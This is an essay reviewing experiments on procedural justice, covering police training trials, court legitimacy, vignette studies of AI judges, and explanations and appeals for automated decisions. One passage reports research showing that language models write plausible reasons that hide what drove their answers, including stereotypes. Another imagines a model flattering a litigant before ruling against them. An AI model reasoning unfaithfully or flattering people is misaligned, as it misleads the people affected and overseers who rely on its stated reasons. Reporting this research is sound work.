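A police force that wants these benefits must first get its officers to behave differently. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested whether training could do this in three American cities: Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. In each city they chose 40 hot spots, which were high-crime residential street segments, and randomly divided them into two groups. They matched 28 officers in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for a 40-hour course, including role-play, in voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. The other officers had half a day's training in ordinary hot-spot policing. Each group of officers patrolled one group of hot spots for nine months.

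Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public. The trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than the others for procedural justice overall. They did clearly better on voice, neutrality and respect, but the difference in trustworthy motives was not significant. They were disrespectful less often (*d* = −0.51) and made over 60% fewer arrests.

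*Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales, Santini and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial in Mexico City, with 1,854 officers, 966 of whom received training. To see how officers behaved on duty, the researchers used a version of mystery shopping, in which shops send people posing as customers to check on staff. Training improved officers' attitudes and behaviour. It worked better for officers who already had a good opinion of citizens and for those whose managers had also taken the course. Officers who patrolled more dangerous areas changed their behaviour less.

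Evidence from official records is weaker. In 2020 George Wood, Tyler and Andrew Papachristos reported that procedural justice training in Chicago had greatly reduced officers' use of force and complaints against them. The department had trained officers in stages, on random dates, so the researchers could compare trained officers with those still waiting. But the groups ranged from 3 officers to 575, and the analysis did not adjust for these differences in size. Wood, Tyler and colleagues explained in *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"* (2021) that this error had inflated the original estimates. They still found suggestive evidence that the training reduced the use of force, but no statistically significant evidence that it reduced complaints.

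Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna, economists who worked on the correction, then developed a more precise method. In *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), they applied it to six years of records on 5,537 officers. Their main estimates were a 5% fall in complaints, with a margin of error from a 13% fall to a 4% rise, and an 18% fall in the use of force, with a margin from a 32% fall to a 3% fall. Some officers may have volunteered for the course before their assigned date, especially near the end of the rollout. When Roth and Sant'Anna left out officers trained in the final year, the estimated fall in force was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

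The Chicago figures also measure something different from the observers' scores. Before the training, Chicago officers received an average of about one complaint every 19 months, so an officer could become much more courteous without a visible change in their record. People may also not complain if they expect nothing to come of it.

Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 American studies of various police reforms, more than half of which concerned body-worn cameras. Use of force was 11% lower with a reform and complaints were 18% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Force and complaints fell by 31% on average in the two studies where participation was voluntary, but hardly changed where it was compulsory. This difference may be due to chance, but it fits the Mexican finding that training does more for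 officers who are already well disposed towards the public. The review also found that researchers rarely check whether officers carry out a reform as intended, so when a reform seems to fail, it is hard to tell whether the idea was bad or was never put into practice.

### Seeing the police as legitimate

Weisburd and colleagues surveyed residents of the hot spots before and after the nine months. The trained officers had become fairer, but residents' ratings of police fairness rose by only 0.10 of a standard deviation compared with ratings on the other streets. Ratings of police legitimacy rose by 0.11 for the city as a whole and fell by 0.11 for the residents' own streets. None of these differences was statistically significant.

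Residents did become less likely to say that the police harassed people on their street (*d* = −0.47) or used too much force there (*d* = −0.34). For these questions, the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily. With the more usual two-tailed test, the harassment result would still be significant but the force result would not. Because arrests fell steeply, residents may also have been reacting to lighter enforcement rather than to officers' better manners.

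The trial could have missed a small improvement in legitimacy, because it had enough streets to detect effects of about 0.20 but not much smaller ones. The trained officers also did only about half of the policing on their streets, and untrained colleagues answered many of the emergency calls. Many residents may never have spoken to a trained officer. But drivers in the Scottish trial had all just met one, and the new approach also had no significant effect on their general trust in the police or their view of its legitimacy.

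The pooled estimate for legitimacy in the table is about as large as the others, but it comes from only seven evaluations and is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The trials therefore have not confirmed the strong link that surveys found, though they do not prove that fair treatment leaves legitimacy unchanged. Nagin and Telep's argument could explain the difference. If people form their opinion of the police over decades, one polite traffic stop is unlikely to change it much.

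Perceived legitimacy also depends on what an authority enforces. In an experiment from *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, 272 Americans with criminal records read about police punishing an act. The researchers varied how fair the procedure was and whether participants were likely to agree morally with the act. People who agreed with the act thought the police much less legitimate, a difference equivalent to a *d* of about 0.8. This effect is several times larger than any the roadside trials produced through courtesy, although a written story can produce a sharper contrast than real life.

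### Obeying the law

The evidence that fair treatment makes people more law-abiding is the weakest of all, partly because researchers have used "compliance" to mean several different things. In the Queensland trial it meant drivers' own reports of complying with the police, which rose by only 0.07 of a standard deviation. The review of 28 studies found a larger effect, but for compliance and cooperation combined. Doing what an officer asks at the roadside, or helping with an inquiry, is quite different from not committing crimes later.

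The hot-spots trial is one of the few to measure crime itself. During the nine-month experiment, police recorded 14% fewer crimes on the streets with trained officers than on the other streets, after allowing for earlier crime levels, a statistically significant difference. This is encouraging, particularly as critics of softer policing had feared that crime would rise. But calls from the public about crime were only 9% lower, which could easily be chance, and in the six months after the experiment the gap in recorded crime shrank to 10% and was no longer significant.

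The measure of crime is also a problem, because a crime enters the police figures only when an officer writes a report. Every arrest produces a report, so officers who make fewer arrests will also record fewer crimes. Weisburd and colleagues reply that the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where neither group made many arrests. Even if crime did fall, greater police legitimacy is unlikely to be the reason, since residents' views of that legitimacy had not changed. Weisburd and colleagues accept that their findings do not support the usual model, in which fair policing reduces crime by making the police more legitimate.

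Nagin and Telep doubt that courtesy could do much about serious crime. Nearly everyone already accepts that robbery and assault are wrong, whatever they think of the police, so a rise in police legitimacy would add little to their reasons for not committing them. This argument is weaker for rules that people follow mainly because an authority made them, such as parking restrictions. Nagin and Telep still want the police to treat people fairly, because they think this has value whether or not it reduces crime. Some critics worry instead that fair treatment pacifies people who have good reason to object.

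### Courts and tribunals

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on fair treatment by courts than by police. A judge cannot easily treat a random half of litigants worse than the rest, and court cases differ more than breath tests do. The two experiments by Hulst and colleagues with real litigants changed the litigants' state of mind but not the judge's conduct. The interviews with felony defendants therefore remain important, although it is hard to infer cause from them. A defendant may have judged the whole procedure more favourably because he received a sentence he could accept.

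The same dispute has arisen over the United States Supreme Court. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* recounts that the political scientist James Gibson denied that perceived procedural justice affects whether people comply with the court's unpopular rulings. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that it does so indirectly, by making the court seem more legitimate. Gibson then questioned whether perceived fairness leads to legitimacy or the other way round. People who already revere the court may assume that its procedures are fair, especially as few of them have seen it at work.

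Researchers have used vignettes to study tribunals. In *Exploring the Role of Procedural Justice in Tribunals and Ombuds*, Creutzfeldt, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025) gave participants a story about a woman called Marta who takes a problem to a tribunal or to an ombuds, an office that investigates complaints. Versions of the story differed in whether the proceedings took place online and whether Marta was treated fairly. Participants then judged how fair the procedure was, how legitimate the institution was and whether they would be willing to use it. The design avoids the usual difficulty of establishing cause and measures fairness and legitimacy separately, but like other vignettes it cannot show whether a real appellant would have accepted losing.

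Vignettes may well move opinions more than field trials do. A vignette usually compares good treatment with bad, whereas a field trial compares good treatment with officers' usual conduct, which may already be quite good. People reading a vignette also have little to go on except the story, while drivers in a field trial have years of other experience with the police.

Most experiments on AI also use vignettes, so they are best compared with vignettes about human officials. If readers rate an AI judge 0.2 of a standard deviation below a human one, the gap is about as large as the gain from Queensland's police script. But the AI figure comes from people reading a story, and the Queensland figure comes from drivers who had just met an officer. The similarity therefore doesn't show that using AI in a real court would reduce goodwill towards the court by as much as the script raised goodwill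 towards the police.

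## Do people value a hearing before an AI judge?

The instrumental account predicts that people will value a hearing before an algorithm about as much as one before a judge, while the relational account predicts they will value it less. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because the parties take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. On that view, speaking to a machine that cannot respond to reasons is not a hearing.

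The most direct evidence comes from two vignette experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm and whether there was a hearing, so they could measure the benefit of a hearing separately for each kind of judge.

### Three lost cases

All the stories are about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the refund case, he pays $2,500 for a camera, finds a smudge on the lens and takes the retailer to arbitration. In the bail case, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks to stay out of jail until his trial. In the sentencing case, he waves a gun during a bank robbery and the teller dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and asks for a light sentence. John always loses. He gets no refund, no bail and the maximum sentence of 15 years. This suits procedural justice theory, which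 is mainly about unwelcome decisions.

Chen and colleagues randomly varied three features of the stories:

- **The decision-maker** was a human or an algorithm. The stories presented both as highly competent.
- **The hearing** either took place or did not. At a hearing before the algorithm, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the story states that the algorithm can evaluate his credibility and emotions.
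- **The reasoning** was either interpretable or not. Interpretable reasoning followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered. Otherwise, the process was too complex to describe in simple terms.

Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair. Study 1, in September 2020, used all three cases and 1,710 people chosen to resemble the US population. Study 2, in March 2021, used only the bail case but had 5,086 participants, to better test whether the benefit of a hearing depends on who holds it.

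| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, Study 1 | Effect on fairness rating, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

All six effects are statistically significant. Chen and colleagues call the lower rating for algorithms the human–AI fairness gap. Their standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so the gap corresponds to a *d* of about 0.24 in Study 1 and 0.33 in Study 2. The benefit of a hearing is about half as large (roughly 0.15). By Cohen's convention, these effects are small.

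The type of case mattered more than the type of judge. When a human decided, the average rating was 3.59 in the refund case and 4.97 in the sentencing case, a difference about three times the fairness gap between human and AI judges. Participants may have thought John was right about the camera, or they may have distrusted private arbitration, an explanation Chen and colleagues consider.

The study gives no good evidence that people object more to an algorithm when the stakes are high and the decision requires moral judgment. The gap was 0.35 points in the refund case, 0.41 in the bail case and 0.56 in the sentencing case. That is the order one would expect if they did, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 300 people read about each combination of case and judge, so the margin of error on a comparison between two gaps is about ±0.45. The study could therefore have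 missed quite a large effect.

### How much a hearing adds

The results of Study 2 fit a simple equation. Let *A* be 1 if an algorithm decides and 0 if a human does, and let *H* be 1 if John has a hearing and 0 if he does not:

average rating = 4.592 − 0.516*A* + 0.355*H* − 0.129*AH*

The last term is the interaction. It applies only when an algorithm holds a hearing, and it measures how far the benefit of that hearing differs from the benefit of a human one. The equation gives these averages, with differences calculated before rounding:

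| | No hearing | Hearing | Benefit of a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 0.36 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| Gap | 0.52 | 0.65 | |

A hearing raises the algorithm's rating from 4.08 to 4.30, which closes 44% of the gap with a human who decides without a hearing. If the algorithm's reasoning is also interpretable, its rating no longer differs significantly from that of a human who offers neither a hearing nor interpretable reasoning. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting, and suggest that courts could use better procedure to make up for the unpopularity of algorithms.

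This compares the best version of the algorithm's procedure with the worst version of the human's. The comparison is relevant where officials now decide from written submissions alone and an algorithm would add a hearing. Where people already get a hearing before a judge, replacing the judge with an algorithm would lower the rating by 0.65 points.

People probably value a hearing less before an algorithm than before a human, perhaps a little over half as much. In Chen and colleagues' Study 1, a hearing added 0.47 points for a human but only 0.13 for an algorithm, a difference that just missed significance (*p* = 0.08). The difference in Study 2 was not statistically significant, and they conclude that a hearing helps algorithms about as much as it helps humans. The data support a weaker conclusion, because the margin of error runs from a benefit 0.33 points smaller with an algorithm to one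 0.07 points larger. Averaged across both studies, with more weight on the more precise one, the benefit is 0.17 points smaller with an algorithm, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.35.

People still seem to see some value in a hearing before an AI judge. In Study 2, the benefit of a hearing before the algorithm was 0.23, with a margin of error from about 0.08 to 0.37, which excludes zero. The true benefit may be larger for both kinds of judge, because about a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had been given a hearing.

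This pattern roughly fits the view that people value a hearing both for its influence over the decision and as a sign of respect, and that an algorithm can offer only the influence. But the purely instrumental account could also explain it if some readers doubted that the algorithm would take in what John said. The results don't support the prediction from fairness heuristic theory that a hearing might matter more with an unfamiliar machine than with a judge.

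### Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness

Chen and colleagues also asked why the algorithm scored lower. After rating fairness, participants in Study 2 rated whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to make his case. They also estimated how often the decision-maker was right. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in fairness ratings each belief explained. If people who gave the same accuracy estimate rated humans and algorithms as equally fair, for example, beliefs about accuracy would explain the whole gap.

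| Belief | Share of the fairness gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker is accurate | 29.3% |
| It considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| It understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John had a chance to put his arguments | 2.0% |

Accuracy and thoroughness therefore seem to matter more than understanding and voice. This is encouraging for supporters of AI judges, because engineers can improve accuracy and publish evidence of it, but may never persuade people that a machine understands them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap could disappear or even reverse in areas where people can check which decisions were right.

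The analysis warrants caution because Chen and colleagues could randomly assign the type of judge but not people's beliefs. Someone who disliked the idea of an algorithm might have rated the procedure unfair and, as a result, rated the algorithm less accurate, rather than the other way around. The researchers adjusted for people's general trust in legal authorities, but they accept that their method needs a strong, unverifiable assumption.

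The small share for voice is also less surprising given the study's design. Whether John had a chance to put his arguments depended mostly on whether the story included a hearing, and equal proportions of the human and algorithm stories included one. "Considered all the relevant facts" is also not clearly separate from being heard. A litigant who worries that a machine will ignore her sister's letter is worried both that it won't be thorough and that her evidence will have no chance to count.

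The stories described the algorithm as highly competent, and in the bail case as very accurate, but participants still thought it less accurate than the human. General assurances evidently did not convince them. Performance figures might, and researchers have begun to produce such figures. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences proposed by language models with those proposed by judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence in such cases, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to it than the judges did.

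This tests consistency more than correctness. Suppose five judges propose sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. Their average is 6, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that proposes 7 years is only one year away, so it is closer to the average than the judges typically are. But if all five judges are too harsh on this kind of defendant, so is the model. The result is still relevant to neutrality, because a defendant's sentence would depend less on which judge she got. The study did not test whether hearing about such results would make people think an AI judge fairer.

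### Later experiments on AI judges

Newer studies have found the fairness gap again. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, with 7,651 participants in total. Participants rated an algorithm as less fair than a human judge, but the gap mostly disappeared when a human kept the final say. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), Demir, Rose and colleagues gave 264 people a legal decision and varied only what they were told about who had made it. People rated both the procedure and the treatment of the person concerned as less fair when they believed the decision came from an AI judge. Because the sample was small, the study is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

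People's trust in an AI judge may depend on the kind of case. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin and colleagues asked 608 Americans to imagine getting a divorce that either a human or an algorithm would judge. The divorce was simple, technically complicated (with a mortgage and an inheritance to divide, for example) or emotionally complicated. Across the paper's experiments, people trusted human judges more and were more willing to take their case to one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complicated.

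This is a better test than a comparison of John Smith's three cases, which differed in the stakes, the kind of question and the type of court all at once. The result also fits findings from outside the courts. *Algorithms in the court* describes some studies in which people saw algorithms as less fair because they lack intuition and subjective judgment, and others in which the difference depended on the task. But Yalcin and colleagues measured trust and willingness to go to court, and someone could trust a judge less without thinking the procedure unfair.

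Some results don't show a preference for human judges. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* mentions an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. In the paper's own two experiments, people acting as jurors received conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI system. According to *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, which reanalysed the data, mitigating circumstances changed the sentences people chose, but whether a recommendation came from the judge or the AI made no significant difference. People may therefore call an AI judge less fair and still give its opinion about as much weight. However, weighing advice as a juror is much easier than having to accept a ruling as a defendant.

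None of these experiments let people argue their own case before a working system. The divorce study came closest, since participants imagined themselves as litigants, but they did not speak to anyone or anything. This matters because Thibaut and Walker found that people on trial do not always value the same things as people watching.

The technology has also changed. Chen and colleagues ran Study 2 about 20 months before ChatGPT's release, and their participants had to imagine an algorithm that turned speech into text and judged emotions. A language model can now ask John when he first noticed the smudge, point out that his photographs seem to contradict him, and let him reply. Litigants might find this a much better hearing than the one in the story, or a worse one if the model misunderstood them or politely agreed with everything they said before ruling against them.

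### People who distrust human judges

The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested in 1977 that the law might seem more impartial if computers took over much of judges' work, because many people believe that judges cannot escape their prejudices and privileged position. If he was right, the fairness gap should be smaller among people with less confidence in the courts.

Research comparing Black and White participants in the United States provides some support for this. Langenbach (2025), in *ACLE Seminar*, presented an earlier stage of the 2026 project, with more than 4,800 observations. Both groups rated algorithms as less fair than human judges, but the gap was significantly smaller among Black participants.

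A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better opinion of AI. Suppose White participants rate human judges 5.0 on average and algorithms 4.4, while Black participants rate them 4.4 and 4.1. The gap is half as large among Black participants, but they also rate the algorithm lower. Results for courts where a judge uses an algorithm suggest that something like this may be happening. Hermstrüwer (2026), in *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, reports that Black participants thought these courts less fair than White participants did. In the published version, Chen and colleagues found that adding a human judge closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A judge's involvement may not do much to reassure people who doubt that judges will treat them fairly.

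Race is only a rough proxy for distrust of the courts, and Black and White Americans may also differ in what they expect from algorithms. A better test would measure how much people trust judges and compare the gap among those with high and low trust. The 2022 experiments included a question about trust in legal authorities, but the researchers used the answers to adjust the mediation analysis, not to make this comparison.

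Distrust of courts could also count against AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, found that people can base their confidence in an AI on their trust in the institution that uses it. Someone who thinks a court is biased may assume that its algorithm is biased too. In a survey of 614 Americans (Kim and Peng, 2026), people who thought that AI makes some groups vulnerable or excludes them were less likely to accept its use in criminal sentencing, while people who placed a high value on social norms were more likely to. An AI judge may therefore appeal to people who blame unfairness on individual judges' prejudices, but not to those who blame the system that appoints the judges and would also choose the software.

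## Do reasons and a right of appeal make an automated decision seem fairer?

A bank's software can refuse a loan, and an employer's can reject a job application, without a hearing. The applicant's first chance to object comes after the decision, so it is important that the institution explmain the decision and let her challenge it. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of significant automated decisions and lets them contest some of these decisions.

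### What counts as an explanation

"Explanation" can mean several things. A system explanation describes how the software works for everyone. For example, a benefits office might publish the facts its model uses and the weight of each. A decision explanation shows which facts led to one result, such as a medical report stating that the claimant can walk 200 metres. Responsive reasons address what the claimant herself said. If she sent a letter from her sister about her bad days, they would explain why the letter did not change the result.

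An office can give responsive reasons only if the claimant has had a voice, but it can give a system explanation or a decision explanation to someone who has said nothing.

A language model can write all of these. If it decides a claim with the sister's letter in its input, it can discuss the letter and say why it carries little weight, so its text has the form of responsive reasons. The text may still be a poor decision explanation, because it can leave out what led the model to its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. On questions about people from different social groups, they defended stereotyped answers without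 mentioning the stereotype.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning included the hint about 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are old, and current ones may do better or worse.

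A judge's written reasons may also leave out what led her to the decision. Reasons are still useful if someone can check them, because an appeal tribunal can assess whether the evidence and the law support a decision, however the judge reached it. This check works less well against bias. If a stereotype changed the result and the model then wrote a defensible argument, a reader of that one case might find nothing wrong. Detecting the bias would require comparing many cases.

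Experiments on automated decisions have mostly tested explanations of how a system works or why it reached a decision. In Chen and colleagues' AI judge experiments, for instance, the interpretable reasoning that raised fairness ratings was a general flowchart. Much less is known about the effect of machine-generated reasons that respond to a person's own arguments, which language models have only recently made possible.

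### Explaining one decision in different ways

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran an early test of four styles of explanation for automated decisions. Participants read about people who had received an unwelcome decision, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. In one story, an insurer's software did not offer a driver the cheapest price.

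| Style | What Sarah would learn |
|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each fact, such as her mileage, counted for or against her |
| Sensitivity | How different each fact would have to be for her to get the cheapest price |
| Case-based | That a similar past customer, Claire, had an accident the following year |
| Demographic | How the software treats people of her age, sex or income in general |

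In the main online experiment, 325 people each read 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style hardly affected their ratings. It made a significant difference to whether they thought the process was fair only in the loan cases, and only barely (*p* = 0.046). In a second experiment, 65 people read about four lenders or insurers that had all turned down the same person, each with a different style of explanation. This time the style did affect ratings, and the case-based explanation was rated worst, especially compared with the sensitivity explanation.

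People therefore seem to notice the style of an explanation mainly when they can compare it with another, which few real applicants can do. The statistical tests compared the four styles with one another, so they don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

Interviews with 19 people suggest why the case-based style did badly. Several objected to software judging a person by what someone else had done. One liked a sensitivity explanation because it told a refused borrower how to succeed next time, for example by asking for a smaller loan. Another complained that an automated system offers "no sense of negotiation". In early testing, people found it hard to interpret a question from Colquitt's scale about whether they had been able to express their views. Binns and colleagues thought the question was partly too specific to human encounters and dropped it, so the ratings don't measure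 voice.

### The power to change the result

Lee, Jain and colleagues' *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) studied a real but small decision. An algorithm divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each among the members of each group, who took their items home afterwards. There were 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven. Each person first spread points over the items according to how much she wanted them, and her score was the number of points she had given to the items she received.

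The algorithm looked for the division with the highest product of everyone's scores. Suppose one division gives three people 500 points each, and another gives them 800, 600 and 200. The uneven division has the higher total (1,600 against 1,500), but the even one has the higher product (125 million against 96 million), so the algorithm would choose the even one. This rule favours more even divisions but doesn't require equality.

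Participants rated the result three times. They first rated it after seeing only who got what, and again after seeing an explanation of the rule (the system explanation) and a table of everyone's points (the decision explanation). They gave the third rating after a chance to try out other divisions, discuss them and change the result as a group. The averages below combine the figures that Lee and colleagues report for people who were satisfied at first and people who were not.

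| Fairness rating (1 to 7) | Result only | After the explanations | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own share | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| The whole division | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The explanations had little effect on average because they moved people in opposite directions. Participants who had been happy with their own share lowered their rating from 6.50 to 5.89, while the others raised theirs from 3.56 to 4.04. Some of this convergence would probably have occurred anyway, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one when asked again. But participants also gave real reasons in interviews. Some had learned that another person badly wanted an item they themselves thought worthless. Others had discovered that they did much better or worse than everyone else, or that they disagreed with the rule. A good explanation of an unfair result should lower its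 rating, so an institution that wants only high ratings has a motive to explain less.

The chance to change the division raised ratings much more, even though only 22% of the groups used it. It gave people decision control as well as process control. In the interviews, 17 people said that trying out alternatives had shown them how hard it was to do better, and 26 valued the acknowledgement they got from others in the discussion. People got the discussion and the power to change the result together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one raised the ratings. Participants rated the fairness of the shares, which is distributive justice, rather than the fairness of the procedure.

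The table of points also led twelve people to conclude that any bad result would be due to how participants had entered their preferences, not to the algorithm. They may have been right about the snacks, but in a benefits office the same reaction would make people less likely to complain about a faulty system.

### Separating explanation from appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied explanation, human oversight and the right of appeal independently. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose application for a loan a bank rejects within a few hours. In half of the versions, Kim learned how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result. In half, a bank employee reviewed cases in which the algorithm's confidence was low. Kim also had one of three positions on appeal:

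- no appeal
- an appeal to the same system, with a chance to object and add information
- a fresh decision by a different person, using the information that Kim had already provided

The explanation improved ratings of informational justice, accounting for 22% of their variation after allowing for the other factors, but had no clear effect on the average procedural rating. The right of appeal raised the procedural rating, accounting for 14% of the variation, which is conventionally a large effect. Human oversight made no difference to the procedural rating. Participants' procedural ratings predicted how fair they found the whole decision about three times as strongly as their informational ratings did. A bank that could offer only one of these remedies would therefore gain more in public opinion from an appeal than from an explanation.

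The effect of the appeal is less impressive than it looks, because one of the seven procedural items asks about the chance to correct a decision. Anyone who has just read that Kim can appeal should agree that the chance exists, and this item rose far more than any other. The items on voice and influence better indicate whether an appeal made people feel that Kim had a say. Their averages, on a scale from −3 to 3, were as follows.

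| | No appeal | Appeal with new information | Fresh human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the result | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

An appeal raised the rating for voice by more than a point, but participants still tended to disagree that Kim had a voice. This may be partly because the appeal came after a refusal. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's timetable experiment, students who spoke after the decision thought the procedure less fair than those who spoke before it. The comparison is loose because Kim's appeal, unlike the students' comments after the decision, could still change the result.

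Yurrita and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall procedural rating between an appeal that let Kim add information and one in which a person made a fresh decision. Adding information gives Kim more process control, so it should have the larger effect under the instrumental account. Under the relational account, the fresh decision should have the larger effect because a human reads Kim's case. But only about 90 people read about each kind of appeal, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

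Of the 134 participants who saw an explanation of the refusal, 51 asked for more information about the process or the algorithm. In a separate paper, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that people who want to contest a decision need to know why the institution built and deployed the system, as well as why it produced a particular result. For example, a claimant who knows that her walking distance counted against her can show that the office measured it wrongly, but to argue that walking distance is a bad test of her disability, she needs to know why the office chose it.

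### Do people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes?

An appeal can reverse a wrong decision, and it can also show that the institution takes the person seriously enough to look again. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) designed an experiment to find out which of these matters to job seekers (*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). If people want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes.

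The study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. The researchers published their analysis plan in June 2026. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers, who each compared eight pairs of hiring systems and, from each pair, chose the one they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems differed at random in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and which of four safeguards they offered.

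| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request (appeal) | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
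| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

An appeal was worth an average of 15.6 points to these job seekers, a little over half as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Its value was almost the same at a 10% error rate as at 30%. If people had valued an appeal in proportion to the mistakes it could correct, it would have added about 8 points at 10% and 23 at 30%. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points would be negligible, and for the appeal they could rule out a change of more than 3. The explanation, the audit and the option of a human evaluation also changed in value by less than 5 points.

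This is strong evidence against the simplest instrumental account, in which applicants value an appeal only for the errors it is likely to fix. It fits the relational account, because an appeal can express respect for an applicant however accurate the system is. But other explanations also fit. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may doubt that an appeal will work at a company whose system makes many mistakes, which could cancel out the greater need for one. Applicants may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

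Third, people considering an appeal may imagine that the system has already rejected them. They would then want an appeal only because it could reverse the decision, and would not care much how often the system rejects others. People may also want a little control for its own sake. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustment allowed was too small to help much.

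An experiment could distinguish some of these explanations by telling applicants how often appeals succeed. If applicants valued an appeal that succeeds 2% of the time nearly as much as one that succeeds 40% of the time, doubts about whether appeals work could not be the reason. The actual participants knew only that a human would review a rejection on request, and appealing took no time or effort. They also chose between descriptions before anyone had rejected them.

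### Removed posts

Social media companies use the same remedies on a much larger scale. When their software or moderators remove a post, the company may notify the author, give a reason and allow an appeal. Researchers can then observe whether the author breaks the rules again, whereas they can rarely observe how borrowers or job applicants behave after a decision.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, found that whether people agreed with a moderation decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than the process it was attributed to. They showed US Facebook users decisions about contentious posts and attributed each at random to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They had expected both panels and juries to seem more legitimate than algorithms, because both are more independent of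 the company. Only expert panels did, and they also seemed more legitimate than juries.

This appears to contradict Tyler and Meares's view that procedure matters more to the public than agreement with the decision, but the experiment is not a full test of that view. Participants knew who had decided, but the four descriptions did not differ in whether the person who wrote the post had a voice, received reasons or was treated with respect. Participants were also observers, and agreement matters more than usual when posts divide opinion. The result suggests that a platform cannot make its decisions on such posts acceptable just by having a more independent body make them.

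Research on whether reasons affect behaviour has to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the removal itself. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the Reddit debating forum ChangeMyView, found that users broke the rules less often after moderators removed one of their comments. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that Facebook users also broke fewer rules after software deleted their comments, as did other people in threads with 20 or fewer comments. Hiding comments instead of deleting them had no significant effect. If rule-breaking falls after a platform begins to explain its removals, the explanations may therefore not be the cause.

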